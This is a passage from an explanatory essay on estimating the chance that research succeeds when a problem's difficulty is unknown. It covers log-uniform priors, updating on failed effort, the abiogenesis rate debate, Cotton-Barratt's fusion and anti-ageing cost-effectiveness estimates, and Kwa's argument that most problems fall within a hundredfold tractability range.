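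Spiegel and Turner preferred the logarithmic prior because it represents not knowing even the order of magnitude. But its lower bound was also arbitrary. They tried other bounds, including some so low that life would start about once in the observable universe. As the lower bound fell, their median estimate of the rate changed relatively little, but the lowest rate they could reasonably exclude fell without limit.

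A 2002 analysis concluded with 95% confidence that the chance of life starting on an Earth-like planet was above 13%. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008) traced this confidence to an unnoticed prior spread evenly over a probability. Such a prior makes a chance between 49% and 51% as plausible as one between 0% and 2%, so it gives almost no weight to chances as small as one in a million. Brewer instead used the 1/D form for the average wait. He could not calculate definite probabilities without an upper limit on the wait, because an early start is almost equally compatible with every wait longer than a few billion years.

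Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, objects that a log-uniform prior can't be objective if someone has to pick its bounds. He instead puts a prior on the share of times that life would start if Earth's history ran again. A share has natural bounds of 0 and 1, and his prior favours values near either end. This avoids having to pick bounds but introduces an arbitrary choice elsewhere. The prior gives only about a 0.06% chance that the share is below one in a million, which nearly rules out a possibility that Spiegel and Turner wanted to leave open.

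Kipping's other, better reply compares two hypotheses, that life starts quickly and that it starts slowly, and asks how much more probable the evidence is under the first. This ratio, called a *Bayes factor*, doesn't depend on a prior over rates. He found it was at least 2.8 using undisputed microfossils and 8.7 using more disputed traces of carbon. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), he raised it to about 13, past the usual threshold of 10 for strong evidence, after a new study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) also finds a factor above 10. It evaluates the hypotheses as they stood before life began on Earth, which is meant to remove the effect of our having to live on a planet with life.

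A Bayes factor multiplies the prior odds, which have to be chosen separately. A factor of 13 turns even odds into a 93% chance that life starts quickly, but it turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into a chance of only 1.3%.

The latest paper hasn't ended the dispute. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show that Brewer's formula and a simplified version of Kipping's fit into a single calculation and differ only in which facts they treat as already known. They still conclude that life's early start doesn't rule out very low rates. *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* (2018) accepts that nobody can calculate the absolute probabilities without knowing the correct prior, and instead uses a log-uniform prior for a question where the choice of prior matters less.

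Evidence about research difficulty is often just as thin. In the running example, 10,000 researcher-years of failure remove a quarter of the log-uniform prior and leave the shape of the rest unchanged, so the estimate for the next 10,000 comes entirely from the prior.

### Whether ignorance justifies any precise prior

Norton thinks it is a mistake to represent ignorance by a probability distribution. The probability of a band of difficulty is the sum of the probabilities of its parts, so it must be at least as high as that of any part, and is usually higher. On his view, someone who is completely ignorant has no reason to believe in the whole band more strongly than in a part of it. He thinks they should hold the same degree of belief in every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible.

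This may well be the right description of complete ignorance, but it gives a funder no way to compare a small budget with a large one, because success within the next doubling would get the same degree of belief as success within the next hundredfold increase. People who set research budgets also usually know enough to find some levels of difficulty absurd.

A less drastic option is to use a set of distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes such a set as a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) argues that sets meet the demand that beliefs shouldn't depend on irrelevant details of how someone presents a problem better than single priors do.

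For the running example, a committee of the log-uniform, log-normal and Pareto priors gives about a 10% chance of success in the next doubling of effort, and 50–76% by the time effort has grown a hundredfold. Adding priors that are uniform in D and in 1/D widens the first figure to 0.1–50%. If a grant would be worth making even at 0.1%, the funder doesn't need to choose between the priors. Otherwise the funder has to decide which priors to include, and that takes the same judgement as choosing a single prior.

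The set of priors can also be too inclusive. If it contains every conceivable prior, some will be so concentrated that no realistic amount of failure shifts them, and the range of probabilities across the set may never narrow. Bradley argues that a large class of these sets avoids the problem. A few broad, smooth priors are probably enough to show which conclusions depend on the choice of prior.

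### Knowledge that should replace the prior

Somebody who knows how a problem is structured should use that knowledge, even if the total difficulty is very uncertain. The simplest case is a known minimum cost, as in Cotton-Barratt's example of the COVID-19 vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent any money on a vaccine for it. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion in spending had an appreciable chance of solving the problem, but going from $1 million to $2 million did not, because neither of the smaller sums could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. A naive logarithmic model would treat both doublings alike.

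Small early sums can still be valuable if they attract later spending, and this effect may bring back roughly logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt doesn't think the effect applied here, because it was obvious that far more than $2 million would follow whatever the early work achieved.

Adding a fixed amount of predictable work to the running example changes the returns a lot near the minimum total and very little far above it. Suppose the research still needs between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and putting the answer into practice needs another 100,000. Doubling the total from 50,000 to 100,000 then adds nothing to the chance of success as judged at the start. The next doubling, to 200,000, adds 50 percentage points, because it covers every case in which the research takes less than 100,000 years. Doubling from one million to two million adds about 8 points, close to the usual 7.5.

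A known slow method has the opposite effect. For instance, mathematicians hoping to find a short proof might know that they could settle the question by checking an enormous number of cases. If the slow method would succeed by a total effort of 100,000 researcher-years, the difficulty can't be greater than that, so all the prior probability above 100,000 moves to a spike at that point. After 10,000 researcher-years of failure, the next doubling still has a 10% chance of success, but the spike holds 67% of the remaining probability. The estimator should check that past work counts towards the slow method, because researchers could have spent all 10,000 researcher-years looking for shortcuts without checking any cases.

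Researchers may also be able to tell that no solution is close. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of fusion, where it's safe to say that an extra $100 today won't produce a working reactor today. If people in the running example can tell that nothing will succeed before 15,000 researcher-years, the chance of success by 20,000 falls from 10% to 4.4%, but the chance by one million only falls from 67% to 65%. Such knowledge therefore matters much more for a short grant than for a long programme.

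Some tasks aren't uncertain enough to need the prior. In Cotton-Barratt's example of providing a laptop for every child, twice the money buys about twice as many laptops. Progress is linear, so each doubling of spending achieves twice as much as the one before. A planner who used a logarithmic model here would badly undervalue later spending.

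## Setting the range, calculating the chance of success and updating on failure

Anyone using a log-uniform prior has to choose a lower bound, an upper bound and the chance that the problem is impossible or harder than the upper bound. Nobody can measure these numbers, so it is fair to ask whether the answer is worth more than the guesses behind it. In the running example, raising the upper bound a hundredfold only lowers the chance of success in the next doubling of effort from 10% to 6%. But halving the chance that the problem is solvable within the bounds halves the answer, so that number deserves the most care.

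### Choosing the three numbers

The estimator should start by imagining the time before anyone worked on the problem, because Cotton-Barratt defines the prior as a judgement of how hard the problem would have looked then. Someone who sets the range with later failures in mind, and then updates on those failures, counts the same evidence twice. From that starting point, the procedure has four steps:

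1. Set the lower bound, x, at the smallest total effort at which a solution would have been plausible. The running example uses 1,000 researcher-years, which is 50 people working for 20 years.
2. Set the upper bound, y, at the total effort by which you would be nearly sure of a solution, assuming that the problem has one within reach.
3. Estimate q, the chance that no amount of effort up to y would solve the problem.
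4. Work out some probabilities that these numbers imply, and change the numbers if you don't believe them.

Large past projects can help set the upper bound. The running example's 10 million researcher-years is about three times the 3.5 million that *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives for all rocketry up to the end of Apollo. A bound of 3.5 million would be too low for someone who thinks a problem might be as hard as Apollo, because it would leave no chance that the problem is harder. Hubinger, for instance, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the evidence hasn't ruled out an Apollo-sized problem, so an estimate based on his view needs a bound well above 3.5 million.

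The third number covers problems that are impossible in principle, impossible in practice, or solvable only with far more than y. A funder choosing a budget can treat all three alike. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes alignment at the top of its scale as "probably impossible in practice, if not in principle". The third number also depends on how success is defined. If the Goldbach conjecture is false, proving it is impossible, but settling it is still possible because a counterexample would be enough.

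Most evidence about whether a problem is solvable comes from sources other than failed attempts to solve it. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* makes a weaker argument of this kind from its author's own experience. The author understands the drives that evolution gave humans and could try to escape them, but chooses not to, which suggests that a simple system of motivation can keep guiding a mind that fully understands it. This is some reason to think alignment is possible, but the post acknowledges a large gap between one person's experience and a tested method for aligning superintelligence.

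For the last step, one check is Cotton-Barratt's 30% limit on each tenfold band, and another is the median. The running example's prior gives a 50% chance that 100,000 researcher-years would be enough, and an estimator who finds this far too optimistic should raise the bounds or q. Davidson did something similar in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). He sometimes used judgements about which probabilities of AGI were reasonable to limit his inputs, and adjusted the two until they agreed. This can lead the estimator to choose the answer first, so it's safer to make these adjustments before calculating the figure that the decision depends on.

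### The chance from one more researcher-year

Funders often want to know what a small amount of extra work would add. Seen from the start, the chance of success by total effort z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. As z grows, only ln(z) changes, and it changes at a rate of 1/z. The marginal chance of success is therefore:

**chance from one more unit of effort at z, seen from the start = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))**

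In the running example, ln(y/x) is 9.21. At 10,000 researcher-years, one more year has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of being the one that solves the problem.

That figure doesn't yet use the fact that the first 10,000 researcher-years failed. That failure rules out every difficulty below z and leaves ln(y/z)/ln(y/x), or 75%, of the probability. Dividing the marginal chance by this 75% gives:

**chance from one more unit of effort after failure up to z = 1 / (z × ln(y/z))**

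This raises the chance from 1 in 92,000 to about 1 in 69,000. The formula no longer contains the lower bound, x, so someone who is sure that the problem is solvable can ignore x once the effort so far has passed it.

Both formulas are only for small additions. Multiplying 1 in 69,000 by another 10,000 researcher-years gives 14.5%, which is too high, because each extra year adds less than the one before. For a larger increase, from z to z₁, the formula is:

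**chance of success between z and z₁, after failure up to z = ln(z₁/z) / ln(y/z)**

For a doubling from 10,000 to 20,000, this is 0.693/6.91, or 10%.

### What failure does to the odds

Before any work, each doubling in the running example had a 7.5% chance of success, but after 10,000 researcher-years of failure the next doubling has a 10% chance. The chance rises because the range contains about 13.3 doublings, all equally likely at the start to contain the solution, and the failed work has eliminated 3.3 of them, so the probability is now spread evenly over the remaining ten.

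Many people have trouble with this kind of reasoning. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a puzzle about a missing letter, which has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. After four empty drawers, the chance that it's anywhere in the desk has fallen to 67%, while the chance that it's in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both are 33%. Of 61 students who answered questions about this puzzle and a similar one about a late bus, only 12 got the direction of both changes right.

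A log-uniform prior that leaves no chance of impossibility is like a desk that certainly contains the letter. Falk and her colleagues compare this certainty to a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes is sure that a pearl is inside one of six plaster busts. Each bust he smashes without finding the pearl raises the chance that it is in the next one, until it is certain to be in the last. In the same way, someone who uses this prior in the running example and has seen five million researcher-years of failure has to conclude that the next five million will certainly succeed. A sensible person would start to doubt the upper bound instead.

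Suppose the estimator gives the problem a 20% chance of being impossible before any work starts. Out of 100 such problems, 20 would be impossible and 80 solvable. The first 10,000 researcher-years on each would solve a quarter of the solvable ones, leaving 60 solvable and 20 impossible. The chance that an unsolved problem is impossible would then be 20 out of 80, or 25%. Doubling the effort would solve about six more of these 80, so the next doubling has a 7.5% chance of success.

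In general, if R is the share of the range that failure has not yet ruled out, ln(y/z)/ln(y/x), then:

**chance of impossibility after failure = q / (q + (1 − q) × R)**

| Effort so far, without success (researcher-years) | Chance of success in the next doubling, if the problem is certainly solvable | Chance that it is impossible, starting from 20% | Chance of success in the next doubling, allowing for impossibility |
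|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 20% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 33% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 5,000,000 | 100% | 77% | 23% |

If the model allows for impossibility, the chance per doubling still rises, but the rise is believable. Allowing for impossibility also fixes an oddity in the chance per researcher-year. If the problem is certain to be solvable, that chance falls until total effort reaches about 37% of the upper bound, or 3.7 million researcher-years, and then starts to rise. An estimator who gets that far should distrust the model, since the chance rises only because the upper bound is getting close. If the initial chance of impossibility is about 10% or more, the chance per researcher-year falls all the way to the upper bound.

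In the discussion under the Global Priorities Project post, Cotton-Barratt suggests that the estimator can skip the update and multiply the value of the work by their best current estimate of the chance that the problem is possible. This is correct as long as the estimate is current. Using the original 80% would cause only a small error for the next doubling, giving 8% instead of 7.5%. After five million researcher-years of failure, the same mistake would give 80% instead of 23%.

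Failure early in the range is weak evidence of impossibility. Another participant in that discussion imagined an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25% chance of being possible and would give up if the chance fell below 10%. If the difficulty is log-uniform, the engineer would give up only after failing across two-thirds of the range on the log scale. In a range like the running example's, that point comes at about 460,000 researcher-years.

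### Whether to keep going

Each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so a rising chance of success per doubling isn't enough to justify continuing. With the 20% chance that the problem is impossible, the next doubling at a million researcher-years is twice as likely to succeed as the one at 10,000, but it takes a hundred times as much work.

Benkert and Letina (2024) study this trade-off in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, using malaria as an example. After Alphonse Laveran found in 1880 that a parasite causes the disease, researchers had to find out how it passed between people. Failing to find the parasite in soil made it more likely that water or mosquitoes carried it, but also more likely that the available methods couldn't detect it at all.

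In their model, at most one of many possible projects will work, all are equally likely to be the one, and the researcher tries the cheapest first. The cost of the remaining projects rises without limit. They prove that if the search is worth starting, it is never best to stop before it succeeds, even though it may go on forever. If the researcher stopped when the next project was just short of being worth its cost, the latest failures would have raised that project's chance of success enough to make it worth trying. But the amount of work in each period shrinks towards zero, so the practical advice is to shrink a failing programme gradually instead of closing it on a fixed date.

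This result assumes that each failure permanently rules out some possibilities, which isn't true of every search. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an AI agent looking through old records for a missing requirement. If the requirement is there, each pass has the same chance of finding it, regardless of how many earlier passes missed it. Suppose there's an 80% chance that the requirement is there and, if it is, a 10% chance that any given pass finds it. The first pass then has an 8% chance of success, which falls to 5.8% for the next pass after ten failures and 3.3% after twenty.

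A research programme that keeps repeating the same sort of attempt may be more like the AI agent than like someone opening drawers. The estimator should be able to say what the failed work ruled out before using the log-uniform formula to argue that failure has improved the odds.

### How much the bounds matter

The table below shows the chance of success from doubling the effort in the running example, from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years, for different upper bounds. Each column assumes a different current estimate of the chance that the problem is solvable within the range.

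| Upper bound (researcher-years) | Certainly solvable | 75% chance of being solvable | 10% chance of being solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 10 million | 10% | 7.5% | 1% |
| 100 million | 7.5% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 billion | 6% | 4.5% | 0.6% |

The objection that the bounds are invented is partly right. No data set contains the upper bound for an unsolved problem, and two careful people could easily differ by a factor of ten. But that difference matters much less here than it would in most estimates. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the upper bound rises a thousandfold and the answer falls by a factor of 2.5. Few people would want an upper bound above a billion researcher-years, which is ten million people working for a century.

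The lower bound matters even less. It affects the answer only through the update on impossibility. If the original chance of impossibility was 20% and the upper bound is 10 million, moving the lower bound from 100 to 10,000 researcher-years changes the chance of success in the next doubling from 7.1% to 8%.

The upper bound matters more when it is close to the effort so far. If the problem is certainly solvable, raising the bound from 10 million to 20 million lowers the chance of success in the next doubling of effort from 10% to 9%. Raising it from 50,000 to 100,000 lowers the chance from 43% to 30%. The result therefore depends heavily on any claim that a problem is nearly solved, and someone who makes that claim should have evidence for it.

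The answer is proportional to the chance that the problem is solvable, but depends only logarithmically on the bounds. A funder who puts the chance of solvability at 10% gets an answer one-tenth as large as one who is sure the problem is solvable, whatever the upper bound. Two reasonable people might easily disagree by that much about a speculative problem. This number is therefore much more open to the criticism of being arbitrary than the bounds are, and the formula can't be used to choose it.

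The two kinds of doubt also overlap. Giving the problem a 20% initial chance of lying beyond 10 million researcher-years makes the next doubling's chance of success 7.5%. Moving the upper bound to 100 million and treating the problem as certainly solvable gives the same figure, because a log-uniform prior from 1,000 to 100 million puts exactly 20% of its probability above 10 million. The two approaches differ only in whether work beyond 10 million researcher-years could ever succeed. A funder considering the next doubling can use either, but using both to express the same doubt would count it twice and lower the estimate to 5.7%.

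### When failure says more than "not yet"

So far, failure has only shown that the threshold lies further on, or perhaps that it doesn't exist. In Wu's model, failure can also be a sign that the approach was flawed. A solver divides a fixed budget of effort among approaches and can think up a new one at any time, at a cost. Each approach is valid or flawed, independently of the others, and only valid ones can succeed. They do so at random, at a steady rate that is higher if the problem is easy. The solver doesn't know which approaches are valid or whether the problem is easy or hard, and prefers to succeed sooner.

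Wu proves that when the difficulty of a problem is unknown, the best plan includes going back to earlier approaches. The solver works on approach A up to a limit, then thinks up approach B and works on it alone up to the same limit. Next, the solver splits effort equally between A and B until both reach a higher limit, and only then thinks up approach C. The limit keeps rising as the number of approaches grows. If the solver knew the difficulty, the best plan would be to work on each approach up to a fixed limit and then drop it permanently.

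In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds twice as fast if the problem is easy. When the solver first leaves A, the chance that A is valid has fallen to 41%. After the same amount of failure on B, the chance that A is valid has risen to 43%, without any more work on A. This is because B's failure has raised the chance that the problem is hard from 60% to 69%, and A's failure is weaker evidence that A is invalid if the problem is hard.

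Despite this, the expected rate of success on A falls by less than 1%. Even a valid approach works slowly if the problem is hard, and the two effects almost cancel. But the expected rate for a new approach falls by about 7%, which makes A worth revisiting.

An estimator learns more from failures spread over many approaches than from the same effort spent on one. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a "hard" problem is impossible, that the initial chance of this is 20%, and that if the problem is solvable, each approach has a one in four chance of being valid. A thorough failure on one approach raises the chance of impossibility to 25%, the same as in the running example. Thorough failures on five approaches raise it to 51%, and on ten to 82%. Ten thousand researcher-years could be consistent with any of these figures, depending on how people divided the work.

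Each failed approach has to have been tried thoroughly enough that a valid one would almost certainly have worked. The failures also have to be independent. Ten research programmes that share one mistaken assumption may count as little more than one approach.

Failure on a fixed set of approaches eventually stops being informative about the problem itself. If hard problems are slow but still solvable, a solver who keeps failing becomes convinced that all the existing approaches are flawed, and work on a flawed approach reveals nothing about difficulty. The solver's belief about the difficulty then gradually returns to where it started, and a new approach looks worth trying again. Wu finds that this solver never stops inventing new approaches. If hard problems are impossible, the solver stops after a limited number, so the chance of impossibility again matters most.

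Real fields may also try fewer approaches than they should. Wu models an entrepreneur who bears the cost of coming up with new ideas but receives only part of the reward for success, and so explores too few. If researchers have similar incentives, a field's failures are weaker evidence that its problem is impossible than one would expect from its total effort.

Wu's model has only two levels of difficulty, and all its approaches look equally promising at first. If some approaches look better than others, returning to an old one can be the best plan even when the solver knows how hard the problem is. So researchers who revisit old ideas aren't necessarily learning that their problem is hard. To use the model, an estimator would also have to guess the chance that a real approach is valid. The model is most useful as a reason to list which approaches people have tried, and how thoroughly, before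 updating on failure.

Researchers can also judge how far the work has got. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares alignment, which has had very roughly 10,000 person-years of work, with other problems after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached that total in the 1880s, when it was nearly finished. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when American engineers were still working from captured German V-2s. The post suggests that alignment looks less finished than steam-engine safety did at that point but further along than rocketry did, and guesses that it is 10–20% done.

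If "done" means the share of the total effort, this implies a difficulty of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. After 10,000 researcher-years of failure, the running example's prior is much less optimistic, with a median difficulty of about 316,000 and only a 33% chance that 100,000 would be enough. Someone who trusts the comparison should move probability towards the lower figures. But people who think alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough would say that most of the visible progress doesn't count, and the post's author admits being unable to disprove this.

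### What to report with an estimate

In the running example, the chance per doubling is 7.5% in at least three cases: before any work starts, if the problem is certainly solvable; after 10,000 researcher-years of failure, if the problem began with a 20% chance of being impossible; and after the same failure, if the problem is certainly solvable and the upper bound is 100 million. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which case the estimator believes applies, or what evidence would change the estimate.

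An estimate should therefore come with the definition of success, the effort so far and what it includes, the amount of new effort, both bounds, and the present chance that the problem is solvable within them. It should also give the answer for a much lower and a much higher upper bound, and say whether the new money would continue an approach that has already failed or start a different one. For the running example, the estimator might write:

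> People have spent 10,000 researcher-years on this problem without solving it. We think there is a 75% chance that it can be solved with less than 10 million researcher-years in total, and that 1,000 was the least that could plausibly have been enough. Another 10,000 researcher-years, spread over approaches much like the existing ones, would have about a 7.5% chance of success. If we kept the 75% but changed the upper bound to 1 million, the chance of success would be 11%. With an upper bound of 1 billion, it would be 4.5%.

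A reader who thinks the chance of solvability is 50% can multiply these figures by two-thirds, and gets 5% for the main estimate.

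## Estimating tractability and the value of extra effort

A funder who knows that another 10,000 researcher-years have a 7.5% chance of solving the running example still can't tell whether they are worth paying for. That depends on what a solution is worth and on what everyone else would do without the funder. If other people would carry on and solve the problem anyway, the funder's effort only makes the solution arrive sooner. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, used the log-uniform model to work out what this speed-up is worth:

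**value of one more unit of effort = B × p / (R × ln(y/z))**

B is the benefit of having the solution for a year, and R is the effort that everyone now puts into the problem each year. As before, z is the total effort so far, and p is the chance that the problem is solved by the time total effort reaches y.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a field spends $5 billion a year and a donor adds one dollar today. The field's total spending is then a dollar higher than it would have been, so it reaches the problem's difficulty one five-billionth of a year sooner. In general, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by one year divided by the field's annual spending when the problem is solved, and each year gained is worth B.

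The next step is to estimate when the problem will be solved. If annual spending has always grown at a constant rate, f, and continues to do so, total effort grows at the same rate, so its logarithm rises by the same amount each year. Under a log-uniform prior, the chance of success is therefore the same each year, about p × f / ln(y/z), until total effort reaches y.

The last step is to add up the time that an extra dollar today would save for each year in which the solution might come. The dollar saves less time if the solution comes later, because the field's spending will have grown. The savings add up to about 1/(R × f), and multiplying this by the annual chance of success and by B gives the formula. The growth rate cancels out because faster growth raises the chance of success each year but also makes the time savings shrink faster. Strictly, the result should also include a factor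 of 1 − z/y, which lowers it by only 1% if y is a hundred times z.

Suppose that total effort in the running example doubles every five years. The field then puts in about 1,390 researcher-years a year. With a 75% chance that 10 million researcher-years would be enough, one more researcher-year brings the solution forward by 41 minutes on average, which is worth about 1/12,800 of a year's benefit. At $200,000 per researcher-year, the extra work pays for itself if a solution is worth more than about $2.6 billion a year.

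The derivation depends on these assumptions:

- Other funders don't change their plans because of the extra effort.
- The solution arrives all at once.
- The value of the solution in a given year doesn't depend on how long people have had it.
- Spending on the problem grows at a constant rate.
- Difficulty is log-uniform between z and y, apart from the chance that the problem needs more than y.
- The benefit of having the solution for a year, in present-value terms, is the same for every year.

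Funders often respond to each other. Cotton-Barratt notes that early work can attract more money by showing that a problem is worth working on, but can also drive money away by using up the best opportunities. As a first approximation, he assumes that funders don't respond.

The assumption about benefits is plausible for a discovery that raises economic output by a fixed percentage, because its annual value grows with the economy, which offsets the discount on later benefits. The assumption fails for a discovery whose annual benefit is fixed in dollars. In that case, if the discount rate equals the growth rate of spending, extra effort is worth about half what the formula gives.

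The formula also leaves out the money that solving the problem sooner would free for other uses. Cotton-Barratt's fuller model includes this money, but he thinks including it will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two for a problem worth funding.

### The fusion estimate

Cotton-Barratt tried the formula on nuclear fusion. He assumed that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there's a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the value of an extra dollar is:

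**0.5 × $1,000 billion / ($5 billion × 4.6) = about $22**

To him, this suggested that the world may be spending far too little on fusion, and that a more careful calculation might be worthwhile. His inputs were rough. In a quick search he found $1.5 billion of annual spending, which he raised to $5 billion to allow for contributions other than money. He guessed that the benefit would be a little over 1% of the world economy.

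Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter most:

| Change to the fusion estimate | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $22 |
| The 50% chance applies to a thousandfold increase in total spending | $14 |
| Annual spending is $10 billion | $11 |
| The annual benefit is $100 billion | $2 |
| The chance of success within the range is 5% | $2 |
| Success is impossible until total spending has doubled | $13 |
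| Success is impossible until total spending has grown tenfold | $4 |

Making the range ten times wider reduces the value by about a third, but cutting the benefit or the chance of success by a factor of ten reduces it by nine-tenths. The last two rows keep the 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, but rule out an early solution. This reduces the value a lot because an extra dollar saves the most time if the solution comes while annual spending is still low. Half of the original $22 comes from the 7.5% chance that fusion succeeds before total spending doubles.

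A short gap matters much less. If researchers can tell that fusion won't work until total spending has risen by another 10%, the value is still about $20. This supports Cotton-Barratt's view that an estimator can usually ignore the fact that nobody will solve a problem today. But the formula fits a problem poorly if nobody could plausibly solve it within a decade or two, and he would use a different model for colonising the stars.

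He also considered a single funder, such as a society deciding how much to spend in total. It can spend a dollar on research now, for a chance of having the solution a year earlier, or keep the dollar for a year and earn interest. Research is the better choice until total spending reaches B × k / i, where i is the interest rate and k is p/ln(y/z). With 3% interest and an even chance of success by the time spending has grown a thousandfold, a society should keep adding money until it has spent about twice the annual benefit of a solution. For fusion, that would be roughly $2 trillion.

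### The match with the ITN framework

The formula has the same three parts as the ITN framework. B corresponds to importance, 1/R to neglectedness and p/ln(y/z) to tractability. Multiplying the tractability term by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives the chance of success per doubling, which is 7.5% for fusion.

Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce the framework, so he took the match as some evidence that it is robust. The evidence is weak, because his approach and the framework both assume that returns diminish roughly logarithmically. The more useful result is a way to quantify tractability, which advocates of the framework had until then mostly judged by intuition.

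Cotton-Barratt also concludes that tractability may matter less than the other two factors. He splits it into three parts: the chance that the problem is ever solved, the width of the range, and an adjustment for whether a solution is plausible at the current level of effort. A perpetual motion machine scores very low on the first part, and travel to other stars scores very low on the third. For a problem that could be anywhere from easy to very hard, only the width matters, and tractability depends on it only logarithmically.

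His rough estimate for anti-ageing research illustrates this. He guessed that stopping most cellular ageing would be worth 250 million years of healthy life a year, that the relevant research gets $1 billion a year, and that there was a 20% chance of success by the time total effort had grown 300-fold. These figures imply a cost of about $114 per year of healthy life. The 300 was a compromise between 10, which he thought too low, and 10,000, which he thought more than enough. Using either extreme would change the answer by a factor of about two. Other uncertainties were larger. He thought the $1 billion could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and an earlier estimate of his had made the field look about a hundred times better.

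### The hundredfold range

In 2022, Thomas Kwa went further in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, which responds to a common argument for working on smaller causes. When one person says that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B, another replies that A might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks this reply is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

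Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that, and gives as examples a Mars colony and the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved.

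A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved after one doubling of effort. People rarely find such a problem that is also important and neglected. So most problems people seriously consider should lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a hundredfold range.

80,000 Hours uses a wider scale. Its scoring table for the share of a problem that a doubling would solve runs from 0.01% to 100%, a factor of ten thousand. But *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), where the charity first defined tractability by doublings, gives examples that span the same hundredfold range as Kwa's: 10–100% for problems where progress is easy and about 1% for problems where it is slow.

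Kwa's lower limit is a 1% chance of success per doubling of effort. Under Cotton-Barratt's formula, a problem that is certainly solvable would have odds that low only if the range of possible difficulty spanned a hundred doublings, a factor of about 10³⁰, which is absurd for any real research programme. Over a thousandfold range, which is about ten doublings, 1% per doubling gives a 10% chance of success. The lower limit is therefore mostly a claim about solvability, namely that the problems people consider usually have at least a 10% chance of being solved with a thousand times the effort.

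Kwa allows three kinds of exception: problems that are impossible in theory, problems where returns are far from logarithmic (such as paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish), and problems with no plan of attack. For the last, Kwa cites the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, despite the rewards for success, because they had no way to begin.

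### Objections to the hundredfold range

One reader asked whether Kwa was assuming the conclusion by taking each doubling of resources to solve a similar share of a problem. Kwa replied that the assumption concerns a single problem as it gets more resources, while the conclusion compares different problems. That is a fair answer, but logarithmic returns alone don't produce the hundredfold range, since a problem could have a steady 0.001% chance of being solved per doubling. The range also depends on the judgement that a thousandfold increase in resources would usually give a decent chance of success, and Kwa supports that judgement with only a couple of examples.

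Another reader pointed out that the same work can belong to problems of very different sizes. Suppose a researcher will solve AI alignment after 20 years. Today's work contributes both to "solve alignment" and to "solve the part that will be done by tomorrow". Both descriptions cover the same actions and resources, so an extra hour has the same value under either. But the whole problem is far more important than tomorrow's part, so tomorrow's part must be far more tractable. Kwa answered that anyone who knows alignment will take 20 years no longer has a prior spread over many orders of magnitude, and that tractability can differ dramatically in such cases.

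Kwa's answer saves the argument only for problems of unknown difficulty. Fields also contain many small, well-understood tasks, and doubling the effort on one might almost guarantee its completion. Moorhouse suggested in the same discussion that tractabilities may look alike partly because people define problems so that most of each one remains unsolved. Few people describe global undernourishment as more than 90% solved, though fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. Redefining a problem this way doesn't change the value of an extra dollar, because importance falls as tractability rises. But it makes comparisons of tractability alone less informative, and errors in setting the problem's boundaries can then distort the whole estimate.

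A third reader tried to refute Kwa by estimating how long a high-school student would need to solve different mathematics problems. The estimates ranged from about 10 hours for a huge multiplication by hand to 100,000 hours or more for a research question far ahead of its time. Leaving out the extremes cut the range to a factor of about 100, and the reader ended up agreeing with Kwa. But these figures measure difficulty after the fact, which can vary enormously between problems that looked equally tractable beforehand.

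Kwa therefore revised the example. If a student has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty without solving it, the chance of success in the next 100 is obviously below 100% and probably above 1%, since some trick might work. A critic objected that the chance could easily be below 1% if the student had already tried every available tool and couldn't learn new ones. Kwa wavered but eventually agreed for some kinds of problem. A research field can usually learn new methods, so Kwa thought it less likely than a lone student to get completely stuck.

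Very neglected fields are the hardest case for Kwa's argument. One commenter had studied adaptation to extreme heat for a prize competition and couldn't find a single organisation to fund. The same commenter gave the example of someone who has a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China but can't spend money on it because of rules on foreign funding. A field may have few resources because people can't use them, so high neglectedness sometimes indicates low tractability. Kwa's exception for problems with no plan of attack covers only some of these cases, since the obstacle can be a law or a lack of institutions.

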